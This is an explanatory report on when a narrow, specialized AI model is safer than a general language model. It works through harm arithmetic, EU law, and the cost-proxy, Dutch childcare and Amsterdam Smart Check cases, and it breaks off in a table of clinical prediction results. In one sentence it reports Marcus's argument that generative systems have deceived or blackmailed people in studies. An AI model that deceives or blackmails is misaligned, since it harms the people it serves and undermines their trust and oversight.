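# When a narrow specialized AI model is a safer choice than a general one

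## What narrow and general models are, and what "safer" means

Hospitals, banks and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, score, predict and write. For many of these jobs they can choose between a narrow model and a general one. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written instructions. A narrow model gives one kind of output, such as a risk score or a label, for one stated task, and its developers train it on labelled examples of that task. A general model is a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It accepts open-ended requests, with or without images, and can attempt many tasks. For example, a bank can buy a narrow model that scores card payments for fraud, or it can describe a payment to a general model and ask whether it looks fraudulent.

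### How a narrow model works

Training starts with past cases marked with the correct answer, such as card payments marked "fraud" or "genuine", or X-rays marked with the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) calls such cases labelled data and the method supervised learning. Many narrow models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The training software runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole set of examples, usually many times. Developers then test the model on labelled cases that they held back from training.

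Developers build the model so that it can only output a score or a label. The last step of a fraud model, for example, is a formula that produces a number between 0 and 1, so no input can make the model return a paragraph or computer code. The number can still be wrong. An X-ray model will return a score for a photograph of a dog, and a model trained on wrong labels will reproduce the mistakes in them.

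### How a general model produces text

A general model is first trained on a much broader task. During this pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A language model mainly learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Nobody has to label the examples, since the text itself contains the answer. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding the responses that people prefer.

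When a user types a request, the model assigns a probability to every text fragment that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely fragments, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments has about 10^470 possible answers that are 100 fragments long. Nearly all of them are gibberish that the model would almost never produce, but nobody can list the rest in advance. By contrast, a fraud model that sorts payments into "refer" and "pass" has two possible outputs.

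The same process explains some familiar faults. A likely continuation may be false, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that general models sometimes give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs.

Organizations usually buy a system that includes a model, rather than the model alone. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and other components. An organization can therefore put limits on the system without changing the model.

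### From a fixed rule to an agent

Between a one-line rule and an AI agent lies a range of systems, and a large organization may run several of them at once.

A fixed rule involves no training. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about British government guidance, uses one to check incoming questions. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, the public record of the system kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the software rejects any question containing a phone number, an email address or a card number. It finds these by pattern, so it treats sixteen digits in a row as a card number. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, but personal details in a form the patterns miss still reach the later stages.

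A scorecard adds up points. On a hospital ward, for example, a nurse records a patient's breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure and other signs, looks up the points for each reading on a chart, and calls a doctor if the total passes a set level. The scorecard is a narrow model, about the simplest kind, if statisticians fitted the points to the records of past patients, but it is a rule with some arithmetic if a committee chose them.

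Boosted decision trees are a common choice in banks. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about a case (is the payment above £500, is the shop abroad?), and the answers determine a small amount to add to or subtract from a score. Training adds trees one at a time, sometimes hundreds of them, each built to correct the errors that remain. The model's output is the sum of these amounts. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, boosting models made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than any other type. Foundation models, the broad class that includes general models, made up 17%. The survey is two years old, and general models probably have a larger share now.

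A single-purpose image network analyzes one kind of picture, such as mammograms. Its early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, later layers combine these into more complex patterns, and the last layer gives a score for how suspicious the image is. Such a network can have millions of weights, and no one can read them the way a nurse reads a scorecard. It still counts as a narrow model because its output is just as limited as a scorecard's.

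A restricted general model is a general model that an organization limits to one job by instructions, filters or further training. It can produce open-ended output and may keep its other abilities. GOV.UK Chat, taken as a whole, is an example. The version that DSIT documented in October 2025 used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the government had not trained any further. Software searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for relevant passages, and the model is instructed to answer only from those passages. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the other limits. A router sorts questions into types such as greetings and requests for advice, one filter blocks unsuitable questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. The chatbot makes no decisions and takes no actions on a user's behalf. In May 2026 the Government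 Digital Service began opening it to all users of the GOV.UK app.

A general assistant is the same technology with few limits on the subjects it covers. A bank's lawyer might use one to summarize a contract and then to redraft a letter. In the Bank of England's survey, foundation models accounted for 29% of AI uses in firms' legal departments, a higher share than in any other business area.

An agent is a general model that can act through tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account, and has some freedom to plan its own steps. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI basics*, a guide for public buyers, gives the example of an agent that tries several times to solve a resident's problem, then contacts a support worker and assigns them the case. The guide warns that when several agents work together, a false output from one can become the input of the next.

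### Specialized is not the same as narrow

Writers on AI disagree about which systems count as narrow. Brookings' *The myth of the monolith* lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as domain-specific. The *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the self-driving car as its example of a narrow system, so a narrow system is not necessarily simple or low-risk. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, calls the distinction "quaint" now that language models are so widespread.

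The distinction is still of some use to an organization that has to choose. A practical test is whether the organization could list every possible kind of output before switching the system on. This is possible for a scorecard or an image network, but not for a language model, whatever the subject.

By this test, a "medical chatbot" built on a language model is specialized in subject but is not a narrow model. Developers make one by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on curated medical data. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) gives Google's Med-PaLM 2 as an example. The extra training improves the model's answers to medical questions, but the model still produces open-ended text rather than a score, and Delcourt, Baek and colleagues point out that language models struggle to recognize and reject requests outside an application's scope.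 Ruani, in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, calls language models tuned to summarize patient notes "narrower systems", which fairly describes their purpose but not what they can produce.

### What "safer" means

One system is safer than another, for a stated use, if it leads to lower expected harm in that use. Expected harm is the average harm over a large number of cases. It has four ingredients: how often errors occur, how bad they are, whether anyone catches them in time, and what else people can make the system do. For a given number of cases,

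expected harm = the sum, over all types of error, of (number of errors × share that nobody catches × harm of one uncaught error) + expected harm from other uses.

The final term depends on the system's misuse surface, which is everything a user, an attacker or the deploying organization could make it do outside its intended use. The term is not zero even for a narrow model. For example, a bank could buy a score to flag single payments for review and then use it to close accounts.

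The words "for a stated use" matter because the same technology can be acceptable in one role and not in another. The Open Contracting Partnership sees little difficulty in a chatbot that helps people apply for unemployment benefits. It warns that a system that decides who qualifies for benefits could create legal trouble, because people have a right to due process and the system cannot fully explain its conclusions. A comparison therefore needs an intended use, meaning a written statement of who may use the system, on which inputs and for which decision. It may also need a separate total of harm for each group of patients or customers, because the average can be low even when most of the harm falls on one group.

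### Counting errors

An organization can measure how often a system errs by running it on cases whose true answers are already known. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In this example, a hospital uses the records of 1,000 past patients to test a narrow model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model assigns each patient one of three risk levels.

| Risk stated by the model | Patients | Had sepsis | Did not have sepsis |
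|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 792 |
| 10% | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| 60% | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

Suppose the hospital sends an alert whenever the stated risk is 10% or more. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, is 42 of 50, or 84%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, is 792 of 950, or 83%. Even so, 158 of the 200 alerts are false, because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it. If the hospital raises the threshold to 60%, the same model's specificity rises to 95% and its sensitivity falls to 60%.

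Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the 800 patients at a stated risk of 1%, 8 had sepsis, exactly 1%, and the 10% group matches as well. In the 60% group, only 30 of 80 patients had it, or about 38%. The model correctly ranks these patients as being at the highest risk but overstates that risk, so a doctor who relied on the 60% figure might treat some of them too aggressively.

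These measures cover how often errors happen, but not the other parts of the definition, which are how much harm the errors do and whether anyone catches them. Suppose a missed case does 100 units of harm unless the staff notice it themselves, which they do half the time, and a false alarm does 1 unit, the harm of an unnecessary blood test. With the alert threshold at 10%, the 8 missed cases and 158 false alarms do 558 units of harm (8 × 0.5 × 100, plus 158). With the threshold at 60%, there are 20 missed cases and 50 false alarms, and the total is 1,050, so the lower threshold is safer. But if the staff noticed 19 of every 20 missed cases, the totals would be 198 and 150, and the higher threshold would be safer, even though the sensitivity and specificity at each threshold would be unchanged.

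The same arithmetic works for a general model if the hospital asks it for a yes or a no. If the hospital asks for a probability, the model generates a figure such as "60%" the same way it generates any other text, so the hospital has to check these figures against outcomes before relying on them. Free text is harder to score. A summary of a patient's notes can contain nothing false and still leave out an allergy, so someone has to decide what counts as an error before scoring the summaries.

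### Two opposing presumptions

Some people presume that limited scope makes a system safer. Marcus (2025), in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, argues that specialized systems such as AlphaFold and Waymo's driving software will not deceive or blackmail anyone because they operate within much narrower parameters, unlike generative systems, which have done so in studies.

The opposite assumption is that general models are now so good that specialization is a handicap. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical test of 38 language models, general-purpose models consistently did better than models specialized in medicine. The paper attributes this to the general models' greater size and more diverse training.

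Other results favor specialization. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians preferred a specialized clinical tool to three leading general models, and *Medmarks* (2026) found that medically fine-tuned models outperformed their original versions. But these studies test systems that answer medical questions in text, so they are of little direct help to a hospital choosing between a general model and a scorecard or an image network.

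## Defining the task and deciding whether any model should do it

"AI for missed appointments" is too vague a task for a hospital to test. It could mean a system that texts reminders, one that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, or one that books two patients into the same slot. These need different technology and do different kinds of harm. Before comparing a narrow model with a general one, the hospital has to describe the job precisely enough that two people reading the description would buy the same thing.

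### Writing the task down

A usable description of the task covers the decision, the input, the permitted output, who acts on it, the harm each kind of error could cause, and whether there are enough correctly labelled past cases. The table describes two uses of one prediction in an outpatient department. The example and its figures are invented.

| | Phoning patients | Double-booking |
|---|---|---|
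| Decision | Whom to phone a week ahead | Which slots to offer to a second patient |
| Input | Attendance record, travel distance, length of wait | The same |
| Permitted output | Probability that the patient will not come | The same |
| Who acts on it | A clerk, who can depart from the list | Booking software, with no check |
| Harm if the patient would have come anyway | An unnecessary call, £4 | Two patients for one slot, £60 in overtime and waiting |
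| Harm if the model misses an absence | An empty slot, £120, and later treatment | The same |
| Labelled past cases | 200,000 appointments, marked attended or missed | The same |

The input, output and labels are the same whether the predictions are used to call patients or to double-book appointments, so any accuracy test would give the same result for both uses. However, the sensible thresholds differ. Suppose a call prevents a third of absences. If *p* is the probability that a patient will not come, a call saves *p* × 1/3 × £120 on average and costs £4, so it is worth making when *p* is above 10%. Double-booking recovers £120 if the first patient stays away and costs £60 if both turn up, so it is worth doing when *p* × 120 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 60, or when *p* is above one third.

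The two uses also affect the same patients differently. Those with a record of missed appointments may have insecure jobs or no car. The phone call helps them, while double-booking gives them the longest waits.

The hospital may not need a prediction at all. If a text message costs 3 pence and prevents one absence in ten, it pays for itself whenever *p*, the patient's probability of missing the appointment, is above 0.25%. Almost every patient is above that level, so the hospital can text everyone.

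Of the items in the table, the labels need the most scrutiny, and one issue is whether there are enough of them. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2016) recommended at least 100 cases with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more, just to test a medical risk model. With 100 true cases, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

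A label may not record exactly what its name suggests. "Missed" in a booking system is close to a fact, although a clerk may have entered a late cancellation under the same code. "Fraud" in a benefits file may be a court's finding or one official's suspicion. Labels may also be missing for some of the people the model will assess. A bank knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

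A general model can start work without labelled cases, but the organization still needs them to find out how often the model is wrong. Where none exist, it is therefore better to limit the model to work that a person can check at a glance, such as finding the page of a file that mentions an allergy, than to let it make the decision.

### Choosing between a rule, a model and neither

A written rule is the natural choice when a law or policy already states the criteria. If everyone over 66 with an income below a set limit qualifies for a payment, software can do the calculation. A model trained on past decisions would only reproduce the mistakes officials made in applying the rule.

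A narrow model suits a task with many verified past cases, the same kind of short output every time, and a recorded outcome close to what the organization cares about. Detecting card fraud is a good example, because customers label the data when they dispute false charges within weeks.

A general model suits a task whose input is free text in many forms, or whose output must be text. A scorecard, for example, can't summarize a ten-page complaint. The case for a general model is strongest when the reader can check the output against the source and catch errors before they do harm.

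Sometimes the description shows that no model should do the job, because staff would do the same thing whatever the score, nobody has ever recorded the outcome that matters, or the organization cannot say what happens to someone when the model's score is wrong.

Public guidance sets out the same order of work. Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* is a checklist for public buyers that deals mainly with running a purchase. It requires the technical team to ask first whether AI is the right tool and which "deterministic and rule-based solutions" might deliver results comparable to generative AI, and only then whether a general-purpose or a specialized model fits.

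The UK Government's AI Playbook tells departments to stay open to the conclusion that AI is not the best solution. It recommends AI for problems that only AI can solve, or where it has significant advantages over existing techniques. It also advises departments to observe how people do the job now, including any biases in the process, and to measure the service as well as the model, since staff may misread or ignore an accurate output. It advises against fully automating decisions on significant matters, such as someone's health or safety, and against using AI on its own where it could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or the environment. General models have become far more capable since the playbook was published in February 2025, but its advice also rests on legal and ethical grounds that still apply when models are more accurate.

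The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* says that before choosing a technique, a team should decide how much explanation the people affected will need, because a full explanation may be impossible for a large language model. A benefits office that must give every rejected applicant a reason can then rule out some designs before spending anything on them.

### What European law restricts

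The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. The first applies when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product-safety law requires an independent conformity assessment of that product. Many diagnostic systems qualify this way, as medical devices.

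The second is through a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes certain uses in recruitment, education, credit and insurance, according to *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that it also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services.

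The provider of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document and register the system, and monitor it after sale. These duties do not apply yet. Legislators postponed them in July 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies. The Commission has until August 2027 to issue final guidelines on classification.

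The EU AI Act assigns a system's risk category according to its use, so a narrow model has no automatic advantage. A model that scores loan applicants is high-risk, but the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. In an example from the European Commission, a system that decides which official should handle a benefit claim falls outside the high-risk entry for benefits because it does not assess whether the claimant is eligible.

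Under the draft guidelines, Wilson Sonsini explains, a general-purpose system may count as intended for high-risk uses unless it is clearly limited to exclude them, and a broad disclaimer is not enough. An organization that puts a multi-purpose assistant to a high-risk use may also take on the provider's duties itself, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm. For example, a council that asked a general assistant to rank benefit claimants could be responsible for the documentation and risk management that it would otherwise expect from the seller of a dedicated scoring product.

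A system stays in the category even if a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as one that organizes the information in CVs for a recruiter. But it does not exempt any Annex III system that profiles individuals, and most models that score people do profile them.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separately limited decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current law as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent.

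A score can fall under this ban even if another organization makes the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An organization therefore cannot rely on a nominal human reviewer to comply with the law.

Article 22 may change, but it stands as it is until the institutions agree on a text. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment that, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), would allow automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft from the member states appeared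 to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Parliament will probably not settle its own before February 2027.

### Predicting cost in place of need

A system can comply with all these rules, pass every accuracy test and still do harm if it predicts the wrong thing. Organizations often cannot measure what they want to know, so developers train the model on a proxy target, a measurable substitute. A narrow model is particularly exposed to this problem because it is trained on only one target.

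The best-known example comes from American hospitals, which use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score at one large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

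The developers had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs from insurance claims, leaving out race. By that standard it worked. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the score was well calibrated for both groups.

At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because the model treated patients with lower costs as healthier. Unequal access to care meant that Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

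The error came from the choice of label, and changing the label reduced it. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the models predicted total cost and 26.7% if they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the developer on its national data, which covered 3.7 million patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced the racial gap in illness among patients with the same score by 84%.

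The new target is also a proxy. Doctors can only record chronic conditions in patients they see, so a count of diagnoses still understates illness among people with poor access to care. The hospital's doctors could choose among the referred patients, but the study found that they corrected only a small part of the bias.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch case, government policy made each of the model's errors extremely costly. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance, and from 2013 it used a risk classification model to select applications for manual review. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a self-learning model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's risk score. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but wasn't told why the model had selected them.

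The label was again a proxy. An incorrect application may lack a signature or misestimate next year's childcare hours, and neither is fraud. Yet the authority treated many parents who made such mistakes as fraudsters. It also applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs could have to repay the whole year's allowance. Families received demands for tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes, and many spent years in debt.

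A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on applicants' nationality.

The model was only partly to blame. Officials had also pursued whole groups of families, without needing a score, because they suspected the families' childcare agencies of fraud, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In the formula for expected harm, the model affected how many errors there were and whom they hit, while policy determined how much harm each error did. The official who was meant to catch errors had nothing to check the score against. If the worst outcome had been a small correction and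 a quick appeal, the same model would still have been unfair but far less destructive.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it designed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for closer investigation. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city did much of what critics of such systems ask for. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which shows how much each factor adds to a score and is related to the boosted trees that banks use. The model used 15 factors, including the applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city hired outside reviewers and consulted a council of benefit recipients, which opposed the project.

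The developers trained the model on the results of past investigations and tested it for bias before using it. They mainly checked how often it flagged people whose applications were in order, and whether this happened more often in some groups than others. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often, even though it had no data on nationality. The team then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, and the gap narrowed sharply.

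From April to July 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The model again treated groups differently, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city had hoped the model would help it investigate fewer people and find more errors, but the pilot found no evidence that it would do either. The alderman responsible ended the project in November 2023.

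One likely cause is the selective labels problem. The past investigations covered people officials had selected, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose a group contains 300 people with correct applications, and the model wrongly flags 20% of such people in the long run. A single pilot could easily show a rate anywhere from about 15% to 25%, so a gap of a few points between two groups of this size may be due to chance.

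A city can run such tests only if it is allowed to look at the sensitive data it keeps out of the model. The European Union's amending regulation has since made the law clearer by allowing organizations that use AI systems, as well as those that develop them, to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It gives "eligibility or risk-scoring tools" for public permits and licences as an example of where bias can shut people out of services.

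Smart Check is evidence both for and against narrow models. Careful design did not produce a fair or useful model, but the city found this out within months and at limited cost because a model with one output and a written purpose was easy to test.

### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that such failures are inherent to the method. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they examined in detail eight consequential examples from fields such as bail, child protection, hiring and lending. They conclude that the systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that redesign does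 not easily fix them. They therefore think the burden of proof should lie with the developer.

The paper's argument combines several objections, some of which the cases above illustrate. The measurable target differs from the real goal, as when cost is used to measure need. The training data differ from the people the model will be used on, and technical corrections do not reliably remove gaps between groups. An accurate prediction may also lead to a bad decision, as when a hospital double-books the patients who find it hardest to attend. The paper adds that people who know how a score works may change their behaviour to suit it, and that those it harms have few ways to contest it.

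Another objection is that an individual's future may be hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades and evictions for children in some 4,000 American families. The teams had thousands of variables on each family, collected over years, but the best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The errors depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on the technique it used. This suggests that the data lacked the necessary information, which a more powerful model would not supply.

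The critique does not cover every narrow model. One that looks for a tumour in an X-ray detects something already present, and a biopsy can confirm it. A model that scores a card payment has a similar advantage. Smart Check and the Dutch model are borderline cases, since they looked for errors in existing applications. But their labels came from officials' judgements, which are much less reliable than biopsies, so most of the objections still apply.

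The usual argument for using a model anyway is that the human process may be worse. Judges, doctors and caseworkers also make predictions, but they don't write down what they are predicting, and nobody tests them for bias before they start work. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested this argument in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. In their simulation, using a model to rank defendants by risk could have reduced crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

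These are large gains, but they come from a simulation. The records do not show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. The simulation also scores judges on an outcome that may be only one of their aims. In practice judges see a score and then decide for themselves, so introducing a model could have a much smaller effect.

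Both sides' arguments therefore depend on how well the present process works, which many organizations never measure. Amsterdam did measure it, and found that its model, Smart Check, was no better than the caseworkers. Without that comparison, the city could have defended Smart Check by pointing to human bias in general. There are also alternatives to both a model and an official's discretion. A hospital with 500 places on a care programme and 2,000 eligible patients could admit those with the most serious diagnoses by a published rule, draw lots among patients with equal claims, or pay for more places.

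### Would a general model have avoided these failures?

In the hospital case, a general model might have avoided the particular mistake because it does not need a cost label. A hospital could give it each patient's record and ask who would benefit most from extra care, and the model could use symptoms and circumstances that never appear in an insurance claim. But it would still rely on unequal records, which show fewer visits and diagnoses for patients who had struggled to get care. The word "benefit" would also leave the target undefined. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source and choose a better target because the developers had stated what the narrow model predicted. An auditor could still find a racial gap in a general model's rankings by comparing them with patients' health, but there would be no label to identify as the source or replace, so the hospital could only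 reword the request and test again.

The Dutch failure would probably have happened with a general model too, and could have been harder to see. A general model could not have softened the all-or-nothing rule. It could have given officials a reason for each flag, which they lacked, but a language model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with what produced its answer. An official who reads a well-written paragraph about "inconsistent childcare hours" may be less inclined to doubt the flag than one who sees only a score. Deleting the nationality field would not have hidden a person's origin, because a model that reads the whole file can infer it from a name or a place of birth.

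Amsterdam could have piloted a general model in the same way, counting wrongful flags in each group, and learned just as much about the results, but it would have had less control over their causes. The developers of Smart Check could list the 15 factors, remove any of them and reweight the training cases. A buyer of a general model offered as a service can do none of that, and the supplier might replace the model between the test and the launch.

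A general model could have been more useful for helping applicants avoid errors. Many of the errors that risk-scoring systems look for are honest mistakes people make on complicated forms. A city could have used a general model to answer applicants' questions in their own language and point out missing documents before they submitted the form. The model would sometimes be wrong, so applicants would need a way to reach an official and protection from penalties for following bad advice. But it would not produce risk scores that could put someone under investigation.

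## Testing both models on the same cases

Once an organization has described the task, it can run both models on past cases and count the errors. Sellers' accuracy figures are a poor substitute because each seller chooses its own test cases, thresholds and definition of an error. For example, a hospital might want software to pick out urgent referral letters from family doctors. It could compare a narrow model, trained on old letters that consultants marked "urgent" or "routine", with a general model instructed to label each letter with one of those two words.

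### Setting up the test

The test letters should come from the hospital's own files and be new to both models. The simplest method is to split the files by date, so that developers train and adjust the models on letters up to a certain day and the hospital tests them on later ones. This is closer to real use than a random split, because a working model always faces letters written after its training. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested fraud models this way on data from a live payment system. The study replayed nine weeks of payments in order, and each week's system could learn only from outcomes at least two weeks old, since customers take time to report fraud.

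Published comparisons can help the hospital draw up a shortlist. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that algorithms kept largely the same ranking across prediction tasks, even randomly generated ones. But the paper covered only two datasets, and it still describes clinically meaningful tasks as essential for deployment decisions.

Both models should get the same information, and only what existed when the letter arrived. If the narrow model uses the patient's age and past appointments, the request to the general model should include them too. The hospital should also put similar effort into tuning each model, because comparing a carefully worded request with a narrow model on its default settings mostly measures the difference in effort. It can do this tuning on a separate set of letters. It should then fix the wording, model versions and thresholds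 in writing before anyone opens the test set, or someone will be tempted to pick the threshold that favours the model they prefer.

The test also needs a simple baseline. If 200 of 10,000 letters are urgent, software that marks every letter "routine" is 98% accurate but misses every urgent letter. A better baseline is a rule that flags any letter containing "urgent" or "suspected cancer". If neither model clearly beats the rule, the hospital should use the rule.

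### What the errors cost

Suppose the two models produce these results on 10,000 letters. The figures are invented.

| | Narrow model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Urgent letters missed, of 200 | 16 | 10 |
| False alarms, of 9,800 routine letters | 490 | 980 |

The general model misses 6 fewer urgent letters than the narrow model but raises 490 more false alarms. If one missed letter does as much harm as *k* false alarms, the narrow model does less harm overall when 6*k* is below 490, which means *k* is below about 82. At *k* = 50, the narrow model's errors do as much harm as 1,290 false alarms, and the general model's do as much as 1,480. At *k* = 100, the totals are 2,090 and 1,980, so the general model is the better choice.

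The consultants should choose *k* before they see the results. A value well above 82 is easy to defend if a missed letter means a cancer diagnosed two months late and a false alarm means ten minutes of a consultant's time, but harder if every false alarm takes an early appointment from a patient who needs it.

The comparison also depends on the models' thresholds. The hospital could lower the narrow model's threshold until it also raised 980 false alarms. If it then caught at least 190 urgent letters, the general model would have no advantage. It is therefore worth planning a second comparison in which both models raise about the same number of false alarms.

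### How far to trust the difference

Because both models read the same letters, the hospital can compare them letter by letter. Suppose both catch 180 of the 200 urgent letters, the narrow model alone catches 4, the general model alone catches 10, and both miss 6. Only the 14 letters on which they differ help show which model is better at catching urgent letters. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would turn up about 18% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Because 18% is above the usual 5% threshold, the general model's lead in sensitivity could be luck. The gap in false alarms is far too large to be explained by luck.

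This uncertainty also affects the break-even value of *k*. On these figures, a 95% confidence interval runs from the general model missing about 1 more letter than the narrow model to missing 13 fewer. If it misses 13 fewer, the break-even value drops from 82 to about 38. If it misses 1 more, the narrow model is better no matter how serious a missed letter is.

If a seller reports that its model made no dangerous errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases is 0.99^300, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Only cases in which the failure could have happened count. Among 300 referral letters, about 6 would be urgent, and a model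 that caught all 6 could still miss as many as 39% of urgent letters in the long run.

Small numbers are also the main reason subgroup results are hard to check. If 20 of the 200 urgent letters concern patients who need an interpreter, a model that misses 8% of all urgent letters would miss 4 or more of those 20 about 7% of the time by chance alone. The hospital can add older letters about patients in small groups to the test, provided it reports those results separately and neither model was trained on the letters.

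### Predicting what will happen to patients

Narrow models do better in most published head-to-head tests on tables of numbers and codes. The broadest such test in medicine, *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025), compared 15 language models with 6 traditional machine-learning models on 7 outcomes. The data came from intensive-care and emergency patients at a Boston hospital, and both types of model were tested on the same patients. For the language models, the researchers turned each patient's diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results into a written description.

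The table gives the best score of each type for five of the outcomes in the older of the study's two datasets. Scores are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who did not. AUC does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Outcome | Best traditional model | Best language model |
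|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Stay longer than 14 days | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.52 |

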